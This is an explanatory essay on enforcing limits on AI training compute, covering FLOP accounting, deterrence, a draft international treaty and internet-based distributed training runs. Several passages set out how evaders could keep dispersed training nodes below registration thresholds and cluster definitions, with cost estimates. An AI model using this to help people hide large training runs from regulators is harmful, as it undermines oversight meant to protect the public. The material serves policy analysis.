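# Enforcing limits on AI training against botnets, wealthy private groups, companies and states

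## What a limit on AI training would forbid and who might break it

A training limit forbids training an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation, or requires permission to do so. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model until it predicts its data well. Most people who propose such a limit want to stop or slow the building of AI systems that humans could not control. They restrict computation because an outside authority can measure it, at least in principle. It is harder to say whether that authority could stop someone determined to break the rule, and the answer probably differs for a criminal with a network of hijacked computers, a rich enthusiast, a large company and a government.

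### Measuring a training run

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the size of the run is the total over the weeks or months it lasts. (FLOP/s means operations per second, the speed of a chip or a group of chips.) For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments into which developers cut the training text). The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Calculating how to change each parameter to improve the prediction takes about twice as much work, which adds another 4.

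Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which it published in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so C is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the same figure from Meta's report.

An inspector who distrusts a developer's values for N and D can instead calculate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. The Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision usual in training, but real runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that. At this rate, Llama's training run would take about 3,000 years on a single H100, and finishing it in 90 days would take about 12,000 H100s. Since chips differ in speed, regulators need a common unit, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent, which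 expresses computing speed as a number of H100s. The older Nvidia A100 has about a third of the H100's speed, so 50 A100s count as roughly 16 H100-equivalents.

The 6ND formula fits pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text. It captures the computation added by later stages, such as fine-tuning, less well, and a law has to state which stages count. Rahman models only pretraining because it is the hardest stage to spread over many places, and an evader who manages it will find the other stages fairly easy.

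### Why the chips matter

At the prices Rahman uses, an installed H100 costs about $50,000, so the 12,000 chips in the example would cost around $600 million. The chips can be counted, and they come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines that TSMC needs. Rahman assumes that nobody can hide a data centre of the size used for the most advanced models, since satellite images show the buildings and grid operators can see how much power they draw.

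Based on these facts, more than two dozen researchers made a drastic proposal in October 2026. As two of them explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, chipmakers would spend about ten years making no chips that can train new frontier models. They would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models and are of little practical use for training. The researchers think this is feasible because training needs so much infrastructure and major chip suppliers hold near-monopolies. The proposal would cut off the supply of new training hardware, but the chips that customers already own would still need to be monitored.

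These arguments are strongest when the chips are all in one building. Rahman worries about low-communication training, in which separate sites, or nodes, work alone for many steps and occasionally exchange compressed updates. Each node could stay below the registration threshold, the size above which owners must declare a group of chips to the authority. He estimates that the hardware for such a run would cost $1.6 million at 10^24 FLOP and $3.8 billion at 10^26. If that is roughly right, a strict limit is much cheaper to evade than a loose one, because it forbids smaller runs that need less hardware.

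A second difficulty is that people fear capability, and computation is only a proxy for it. Training methods improve, so the same number of FLOP produces a better model each year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said a law could slow the frontier by capping the computing power that companies use to advance capabilities, or by forbidding them to train and deploy models past a certain capability without adequate safeguards. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he prefers the capability rule. That rule targets the danger more directly, but an enforcer can't test a model until it exists, and counting chips can give earlier warning.

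Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead restrict the share of a company's computing power that goes into research on capabilities. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay a sharp acceleration in AI-driven AI research by one year. The cap may work for companies that let auditors in, but it does nothing about a site the auditor doesn't know about.

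### Four kinds of evader

An evader is anyone who trains a model above the limit while hiding it from the authority. Possible evaders differ enough that a measure that stops one may be useless against another.

| Evader | Money | Access to chips | Fear of punishment | Reach of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet operator | Usually modest, but the machines are free | Many ordinary devices, few AI chips | Low; already a criminal | Poor if the operator lives where police will not act |
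| Private group | From volunteers' pocket money to a billionaire's fortune | Can buy or pool chips in moderate numbers | High for most people, low for the committed | Good once police know the members, who may live in several countries |
| Company | Up to many billions of dollars | Buys thousands of chips openly | High; it has revenue, property and executives to lose | Strong at home, weaker abroad |
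| State | A national budget | Buys, manufactures or smuggles them | Fears sanctions or attack more than courts | Depends on what other states will do |

A botnet is a network of computers or devices infected with malicious software and controlled remotely without their owners' consent. It would appeal to someone training an AI because the machines are free. But criminals infect badly protected devices, which tend to be home computers, routers and cameras, and these are poor substitutes for AI chips.

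Large AI companies could probably afford to break a limit on training. UA.News reports that Anthropic, for example, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. But a court could seize such a company's assets, and any of its thousands of employees might reveal the violation.

Only some violators need to hide. Botnet operators and private groups do, because the police could close an operation run openly. A company could move its training to a state that has not joined the treaty (a non-party) and continue in full view. A government can defect by cheating while it remains in the treaty, or by leaving and training openly. It can also refuse to join, in which case it breaks no promise by training.

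Stopping an open violation depends on whether other governments respond within the breakout time, and better detection doesn't help. The breakout time is how long a violator needs to get from its permitted position to the forbidden capability. It might be short for a state that already owns a large stock of chips for permitted work.

### When punishment deters

The economics of crime supplies a basic condition. Punishment deters a rational violator when

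p × F > G

where p is the chance of being caught and punished, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the violation. If a company expects to gain $10 billion and puts its chance of punishment at one in five, the penalty has to exceed $50 billion.

One in five is not an especially pessimistic figure, because p is the product of several chances. Suppose the authority has an 80 percent chance of noticing a suspicious site, a 50 percent chance of then proving what the site was for, and a 50 percent chance of getting a penalty imposed. Multiplied together, these give 20 percent. On the second step, Rahman points out that a regulator who finds one node may still be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training operation.

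Legislators can raise F more easily than p, and one bill in the US Congress would raise it a lot. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their own proposal, sets out prison terms of up to 20 years for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. According to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, the prison terms would apply to decision-makers at authorised companies and to outsiders who recklessly break the rules, while other staff would face a ten-year ban from the industry, with possible exemptions for whistleblowers. A guilty company could lose its authorisation, its assets and its intellectual property. Executives would have good reason to fear these penalties, but a botnet operator in a country that does not extradite its citizens would have very little, and a foreign government would have none.

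The condition's first weak point is that some evaders do not expect punishment. Violators act on their own estimate of p, whatever its true value. If that estimate is close to zero, doubling the sentence adds almost no deterrence.

Some gains are also larger than any penalty. A fine cannot take more than the offender has, so no fine will stop a group that has $100 million and values success at $1 billion, even if the group is certain to be caught. Individuals can also be imprisoned, but governments face no equivalent penalty. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). "Superintelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general, and he was describing a race with China to develop it. A government that believed the winner takes everything would accept heavy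 sanctions to get there first, and even heavier ones if it suspected that a rival was already cheating.

Punishment cannot undo some of the harm from a forbidden training run. A finished model is a set of files, and imprisoning its makers would not recover copies they had already given to other people or reverse the disaster that the limit was meant to prevent. An authority can tolerate a certain number of ordinary crimes and punish the culprits later, but it cannot take that approach to training runs if a single forbidden one could be catastrophic.

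The authority has to rely on prevention against these evaders, either by keeping chips from them or by finding the training run before it finishes. Longer runs are much more likely to be found. If the authority had a 5 percent chance each month of discovering a hidden site, independent from one month to the next, it would catch a three-month run about 14 percent of the time and a two-year run about 71 percent of the time. A shortage of chips therefore slows an evader's training and also raises the risk of discovery. A state with plenty of hardware can finish sooner and avoid much of that risk.

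### The political position in December 2026

No binding limit on AI training is in force anywhere. The European Union and California attach duties to large training runs but do not forbid them, and the White House's September accord with AI companies is voluntary.

Pressure for something stronger grew over the summer. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*), but did not name a limit.

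In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House's text refers to "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council's refers to AI, according to a side-by-side comparison in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

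Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety but gives no terms, and it is weak evidence that they reached one. None of these accounts mentions a cap on training. On the same day Trump told the leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

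The companies have gone further than the governments but have stopped short of a ban. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. He did not specify the initial limit (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). Eight days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that halting AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked instead for a law to slow it. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, but it can reverse that decision at any time.

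The nearest thing to a binding limit is the Sanders–Casar bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence. Its sponsors define this chiefly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause the development of models trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, was trained with nearly four times that many operations. Both versions of the bill were still in committee after the November elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds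 vote in each chamber.

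## A draft treaty with a very low limit

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty that would stop nearly all large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The researchers want the halt to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would register chips and check training runs.

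The paper concedes that governments don't currently have the political will for this treaty. It claims only that the treaty's rules would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted them soon. The draft is therefore a useful test of how much enforcement work remains once much of the politics is set aside.

### What the treaty bans

The main rule bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Meta used about 38 times as much for Llama 3.1-405B. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer has to report its plans in advance, submit its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

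A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of a finished model. It mainly targets existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the files of many. Nobody can take back those files, but the authors think governments could still prevent large modifications to the models. The treaty counts all further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, so a developer could not resume pretraining an old model under the higher limit.

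The treaty also sets a registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Any larger group of chips must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that they would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, assuming a fast, low-precision number format and half the chips' rated speed. At ordinary precision and 40 percent of rated speed, 10^24 FLOP would take five years. The chip rule therefore does much to enforce the training limit, because an owner who stays below the threshold can break the limit only very slowly unless he combines his chips with other people's.

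### Which chips count as one cluster

To apply the 16-chip threshold, inspectors need to know which chips to add together. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on a shared task. Three servers with eight H100s each therefore form a cluster of 24 chips if they are in the same building.

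The draft treaty sets the threshold at 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so ordinary homes and offices would not be counted as a cluster by accident. But low-communication training is designed for slow connections. Ten sites with 16 chips each could train one model together without a fast link. They would still count as a single illegal cluster of 160 chips because they work on a shared task, but an inspector couldn't tell that from the hardware, so someone would have to discover the cooperation another way. At Rahman's estimate of $1.6 million for a dispersed run at 10^24 FLOP, many groups could probably afford to try.

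The draft partly addresses this in two ways. Chips also count as a covered cluster if their combined memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. In low-communication training, each node usually holds a full copy of the model, so limiting a node's memory limits the model's size. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated version on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts only computing speed, not memory. Both versions also restrict research into distributed training, but methods that researchers have already published would remain available.

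### What happens to one chip

Suppose a start-up keeps 64 H100s in a rented room. When the treaty takes effect, the company has to report them to its own government. Officials check such reports against the sales records of chipmakers and server companies, and interview the technicians who build data centres. Within 120 days, the government sends the Technical Body a register of all covered clusters, listing the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. It updates the register at least every 90 days.

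Owners of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents then have to transfer them to a shared, monitored site, while a data centre with more than 10,000 can usually stay where it is. The government gives 14 days' notice, the Technical Body approves the transfer, and inspectors may watch it. The start-up still owns its chips, and it uses them remotely as cloud computing customers already do. Governments could offer cheap electricity at the new site or buy the chips outright.

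Inspectors at the site have to work out whether the start-up is only running existing models, which is allowed, or training a large new one, which is not. They can use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and require slow cables between groups of chips. Slow cables obstruct training much more than running a model, because chips training a model together constantly exchange large updates, while running one needs little traffic between groups. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) describes another check, in which the owner declares every job and inspectors repeat a small part of it elsewhere to see whether the results match. He says research on all these methods is at an early stage, and he doubts whether slow cables would still work if distributed training improved. Security features inside the chips might eventually replace permanent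 inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect these features to need another two to five years of development.

If the inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the start-up has to switch them off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. Because doubt is enough to require this, inspectors avoid much of the difficulty of proving what a declared site was for. The rule does not help with a node of 16 chips or fewer, which its owner never has to declare.

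A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. The same system covers new chips from the factory onwards, and a factory that the Technical Body cannot monitor has to stop making them. Scher guesses that about three factories in the world make the main processors for AI chips, so he thinks inspectors could track everything that leaves them.

Old chips in small clusters are harder to find. The treaty gives governments 120 days to find and move every covered cluster, but the paper's timetable is slower. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, then spend up to two years tracking down the rest. These dates roughly follow the time a cluster needs to break the training limit, which is 12 days for 1,000 chips and 117 days for 100. The dates fit poorly for clusters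 between those sizes. One with 900 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days but might not be registered until day 100.

### What happens after a violation

Suppose that satellite images and an engineer who has fled abroad both suggest that a member state is hiding a data centre. To encourage such evidence, the treaty bars members from concealing sites from each other's satellites and requires them to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Finding a well-hidden state facility is a separate, hard problem, but assume that this evidence is good enough to act on.

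A state that suspects another can begin by asking it for an explanation under Article XI. The suspected state has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the state that asked can request a challenge inspection from the Executive Council under Article X. Once the council approves, the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both states must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

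However, the council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries whose cheating would matter most, could each block an inspection of their own territory. The version on the book's website has a council of 15 that decides by majority vote, which would make inspections easier to approve. But a great power may refuse to join a treaty under which other countries can outvote it.

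Even if the inspection were blocked, the United States and China would both still receive all of the Technical Body's information and run their own verification programmes. If the council agreed that a violation had occurred, it could impose extra monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Article XII also allows any member to take protective action on its own if it has credible evidence. Except in an emergency, the member should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

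The attacker must announce its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards, although a council member that carried it out could presumably block a finding against itself.

The treaty makes force easier to justify by defining unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. An accuser has to prove only the size of the run, not the intention behind it. A dispute between the United States and China over a blocked inspection could therefore lead fairly directly to one nuclear power attacking the other. The attacked state seems unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate.

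The process may also be too slow. The questions and the inspection could take six days, and the council's deliberations, for which the treaty sets no deadline, would add to that. By the paper's figures, 10,000 H100s could exceed the training limit in little more than a day. A state could skip the questions and request an inspection immediately, but even that would probably be too late unless someone had noticed the site during construction.

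The steps rest on different kinds of pressure:

| Step | What makes states or owners comply |
|---|---|
| Joining the treaty | Persuasion, shared computing power and help with costs |
| Registering and moving chips | National law, with some compensation |
| Keeping chips from non-parties | Trade measures |
| Explaining a suspicious site and admitting inspectors | A promise to cooperate, and fear of the later steps |
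| Stopping after a confirmed violation | Sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans |
| Stopping when sanctions fail | Sabotage, seizure or military attack |

### States outside the treaty

Only members would be allowed to own AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members, and would need permission to sell non-members other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent monitored computing power in a member state, although members could stop this too.

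The MIRI Technical Governance Team would add import bans on AI services from non-parties. It also wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they move to a non-party to continue forbidden work. It suggests attracting members by offering access to shared computing power and having the large founding states pay for most of the early monitoring. It expects a non-party's stock of useful chips to shrink as the chips wear out and become obsolete, which is plausible if China joins, because the coalition would then contain nearly every important chip supplier.

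States that never agreed to the treaty also face protective action. The proposed justification is the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attack, and a state bombed for training a model would surely deny having carried one out.

A member can leave after 12 months' notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its covered clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. It can still be attacked afterwards if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work in practice, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. A government that left to race towards superintelligence would have little reason to spend its last year giving up its chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could install switches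 that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but they leave this out of the draft.

The breakout time is short because Scher and colleagues chose to keep existing chips, since people get so much use from existing AI. If members destroyed those chips and closed the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues rely on monitoring to make up for the shorter warning. The October 2026 proposal to make only inference chips for ten years would rely less on monitoring, at least for new hardware.

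The plan depends heavily on persuasion. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no leader who understood the danger would want to cheat, because superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else. The page concedes that a reckless leader might gamble if he saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but it argues that the evidence does not support such good odds and that an alliance of frightened great powers could deter him anyway. Enforcement would be easier if governments believed this, but Trump's talk of a race with China suggests that the United States, one of the treaty's two founding members, does not.

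### Why the limit is so low

Other proposals set higher limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of the initial ceilings in regulatory proposals, with closer scrutiny for runs that cross it. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, have proposed limits of 10^27 FLOP.

The choice greatly affects the size of site that inspectors have to find. The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, Rahman's price of $50,000 for an installed H100, and a run of 90 days. The last column is based on what Scher and colleagues expect about finding data centres of different sizes.

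| Limit (FLOP) | H100s needed | Cost of chips | Chance of finding them in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 130 | $6.5 million | Doubtful |
| 10^25 | 1,300 | $65 million | Unclear |
| 10^27 | 130,000 | $6.5 billion | Very good |

A low limit is harder to enforce, but it buys time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. The time before a capability that now needs H FLOP becomes possible at a lower limit L is then

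years = log(H/L) / log 3

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would delay a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today by a little over six years, or about two years for each factor of ten.

Some of that time has already passed. The draft treaty sets its limit slightly below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. If the trend has held, a developer in December 2026 could match DeepSeek-V3 with at most 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the limit.

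The registration threshold would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and two after two years. Ordinary computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. According to the paper, probably no one could monitor those, and it would be wrong to do so. The treaty would therefore restrict algorithm research as well as chips. The head of the Technical Body could also lower the limits immediately for 30 days, but either the United States or China could veto an extension.

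Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower the limit when a new model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than earlier ones. That would keep the limit closer to what people fear, but each reduction would bring more owners and smaller sites under the rules.

A limit of 10^27 FLOP would directly affect only a few companies and governments, but a 16-chip threshold would also cover start-ups, universities and research institutes. Most AI chips are in a few large data centres, while most clusters are small, so inspectors would spend much of their effort on a small share of the world's computing power. The research rules would apply even more widely. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main chip companies have around a million employees, although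 Scher and colleagues would probably monitor the companies rather than each worker.

### Objections and replies

Many people will object to a limit on what private individuals can own. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Yes" and admits that something would be lost. It argues that a limit set too low would hamper a few people's projects, while one set too high could kill everyone. Very few individuals would notice a limit of eight H100s, it says, because nine would cost at least $270,000. This is a fair answer at present prices, but it gets weaker as chips become cheaper. The treaty deals with that by restricting the design of better chips, which is a further loss.

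Governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. An authoritarian member state could still use the research rules against its own scientists, and the treaty gives outsiders few ways to stop it.

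The authors say that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they defend a ban here because progress can come in jumps that no inspector would see in advance. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, a gain equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The treaty restricts work on general-purpose training methods, distributed training and better AI chips, and exempts applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. The version on the book's website is broader and restricts research into any kind of AI beyond machine learning.

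Scher points to American nuclear law as a precedent because it treats certain ideas as secret from the moment someone has them, though he adds that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. He also considers verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Interviews, employment records and resident auditors might expose a large project, but a few people with ordinary computers would be much harder to catch. If AI systems did most of the research, inspectors would also have to monitor how everyone used existing models.

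Critics can also say that the limits are guesses, and the authors agree. Scher's talk in August 2025 used a threshold of eight H100-equivalents, and by November the published treaty used 16. He compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it is sensible to brake before you know exactly where the edge is. This is a good argument for a low limit, but it would equally support 10^23 FLOP or four chips. The authors did not go below 16 partly to spare hobbyists and partly because they doubt that governments could find anything smaller, and they expect enforcement to be difficult even at 16.

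## Volunteer groups that train models over the internet

Several groups already train language models over the internet, using chips that belong to different people in different countries. Most of the organisers are start-ups and enthusiasts who don't want powerful AI to belong to only a few companies, and they publish their methods and results. Their projects are good evidence of how large a training run can get without a data centre, and of what authorities would face if such a network kept training after a limit took effect.

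### Why training normally needs fast links

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the model processes a batch of text, and the computers calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter. The simplest way to share this work among machines is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The machines then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, which keeps the copies identical. But they have to exchange gradients at every step, and each gradient contains as many numbers as the model has parameters.

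Links inside a data centre can carry up to 3.2 terabits per second, according to Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, which is some 50,000 times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what that would mean for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its developers trained it in about 235,000 steps. At 32 bits per number, the time to send and receive one gradient would be

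2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

and 235,000 of these exchanges would take about 5,000 years.

### How nodes can work alone for longer

Low-communication training makes the exchanges rarer and smaller. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It repeats a cycle:

1. Every node receives the same copy of the model.
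2. Each node trains its copy alone, on its own share of the data, for several hundred steps.
3. Each node calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the cycle and sends out the difference.
4. The nodes average the differences, use the average to update the shared model, and start again from the new version.

The update also includes momentum, meaning that part of the movement from earlier cycles carries over into the next one.

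Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight nodes that exchanged their changes every 500 steps. On a model with 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02. Ordinary training on the same amount of data, with an exchange at every step, did slightly worse, at 15.30. Nodes could work alone for 1,000 steps with little harm to the results. But the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1-405B.

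Exchanging every 500 steps would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years to ten, which is still far too long, so later methods also compress each message. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SparseLoCo, which divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, or 146 times less. The node stores what it did not send and adds most of it to the next message, so a small but persistent change is eventually sent.

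In the Covenant-72B run, the nodes exchanged these messages every 30 steps. The two savings together reduce traffic by a factor of about 4,400, which would cut the 5,000 years to just over one. In practice, each node must also download every other node's messages, so traffic grows with the size of the network. Epoch AI lists other savings, such as sending one part of the model while the rest continues to train. It thinks a combination of methods could probably support training at the scale of today's largest models, although nobody has tried all of them together on a large run.

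Memory is a separate obstacle. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these methods still train the entire model on every node. A model with 72 billion parameters takes up about 144 gigabytes at the usual precision, and training it needs several times that, far more than a home graphics card has. The start-up Pluralis avoids this problem by giving each device only a few layers of the model. In one of its public runs, more than 1,700 consumer graphics processors (GPUs) trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters. Home computers can therefore take part, but so far only in training small models.

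### What the method costs in efficiency

Copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of the training. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with up to eight nodes in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. With eight nodes, prediction error was 3.9 percent higher than under ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 percent higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two nodes, the larger models did slightly better than under ordinary training.

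Small differences in prediction error take a lot of computation to make up. Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation, so the eight nodes need about 1.5 times as many FLOP for the same result. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, a network of n nodes needs

1.5^(log n / log 8)

times as much computation as a single site. That is about 1.8 times for 20 nodes and 6 times for 10,000. Nobody has measured the loss for thousands of nodes, and since it shrinks as models grow, the second figure may be too pessimistic. But heavy compression also does some damage, which the formula leaves out.

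A training limit applies to FLOP wherever they take place, so a network that stopped just below the limit would get a weaker model than a data centre that did the same. To match the data centre's model, the network would need more chips or more time, either of which would make it easier to find.

### The runs so far

Three public runs give a fair picture of progress. The FLOP totals in the table follow from the 6ND formula.

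| Run | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 30 providers; up to 14 nodes at once |
| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70; up to 20 nodes at once |

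Prime Intellect, an American start-up, organised INTELLECT-1 with companies and individuals in five countries who lent machines containing eight H100s each. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, each machine trained on its own for about 38 minutes, and then the machines spent one to seven minutes averaging their changes to the model. The chips spent 83 percent of the time computing when the machines were on three continents, and 96 percent when all of them were in the United States. Distance therefore slowed training only a little, but the network never had more than 112 H100s.

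Covenant AI let people join without approval. They registered on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency, TAO. A participant called the validator tested the updates on small samples of text and chose up to 20 for each round. It also checked whether an update helped more with the data assigned to its sender than with other data, which made it harder to get paid for copied work. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication.

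BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes these participants as anonymous people on home internet connections. That seems unlikely for most of them, because Lidin and colleagues expected each to supply at least eight Nvidia B200s, a newer chip more than twice as fast as the H100. Such a machine costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The reported connection speeds, up to 500 megabits per second for downloads, are also puzzling. With the compression described above, each update would be about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 20 would take ten minutes, not 70 seconds. Perhaps these speeds are per chip, which would give each machine eight times as much. Either way, most of the computing probably happened in commercial data centres.

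Covenant-72B is much better than the earlier models. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score about 25 percent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent and Consilience 24.2 percent. Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, scored 65.6 percent. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models had different data and training recipes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judges that such a model would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but would seem a bit old-fashioned in 2026. On that evidence, the best open network was two or three years behind the companies.

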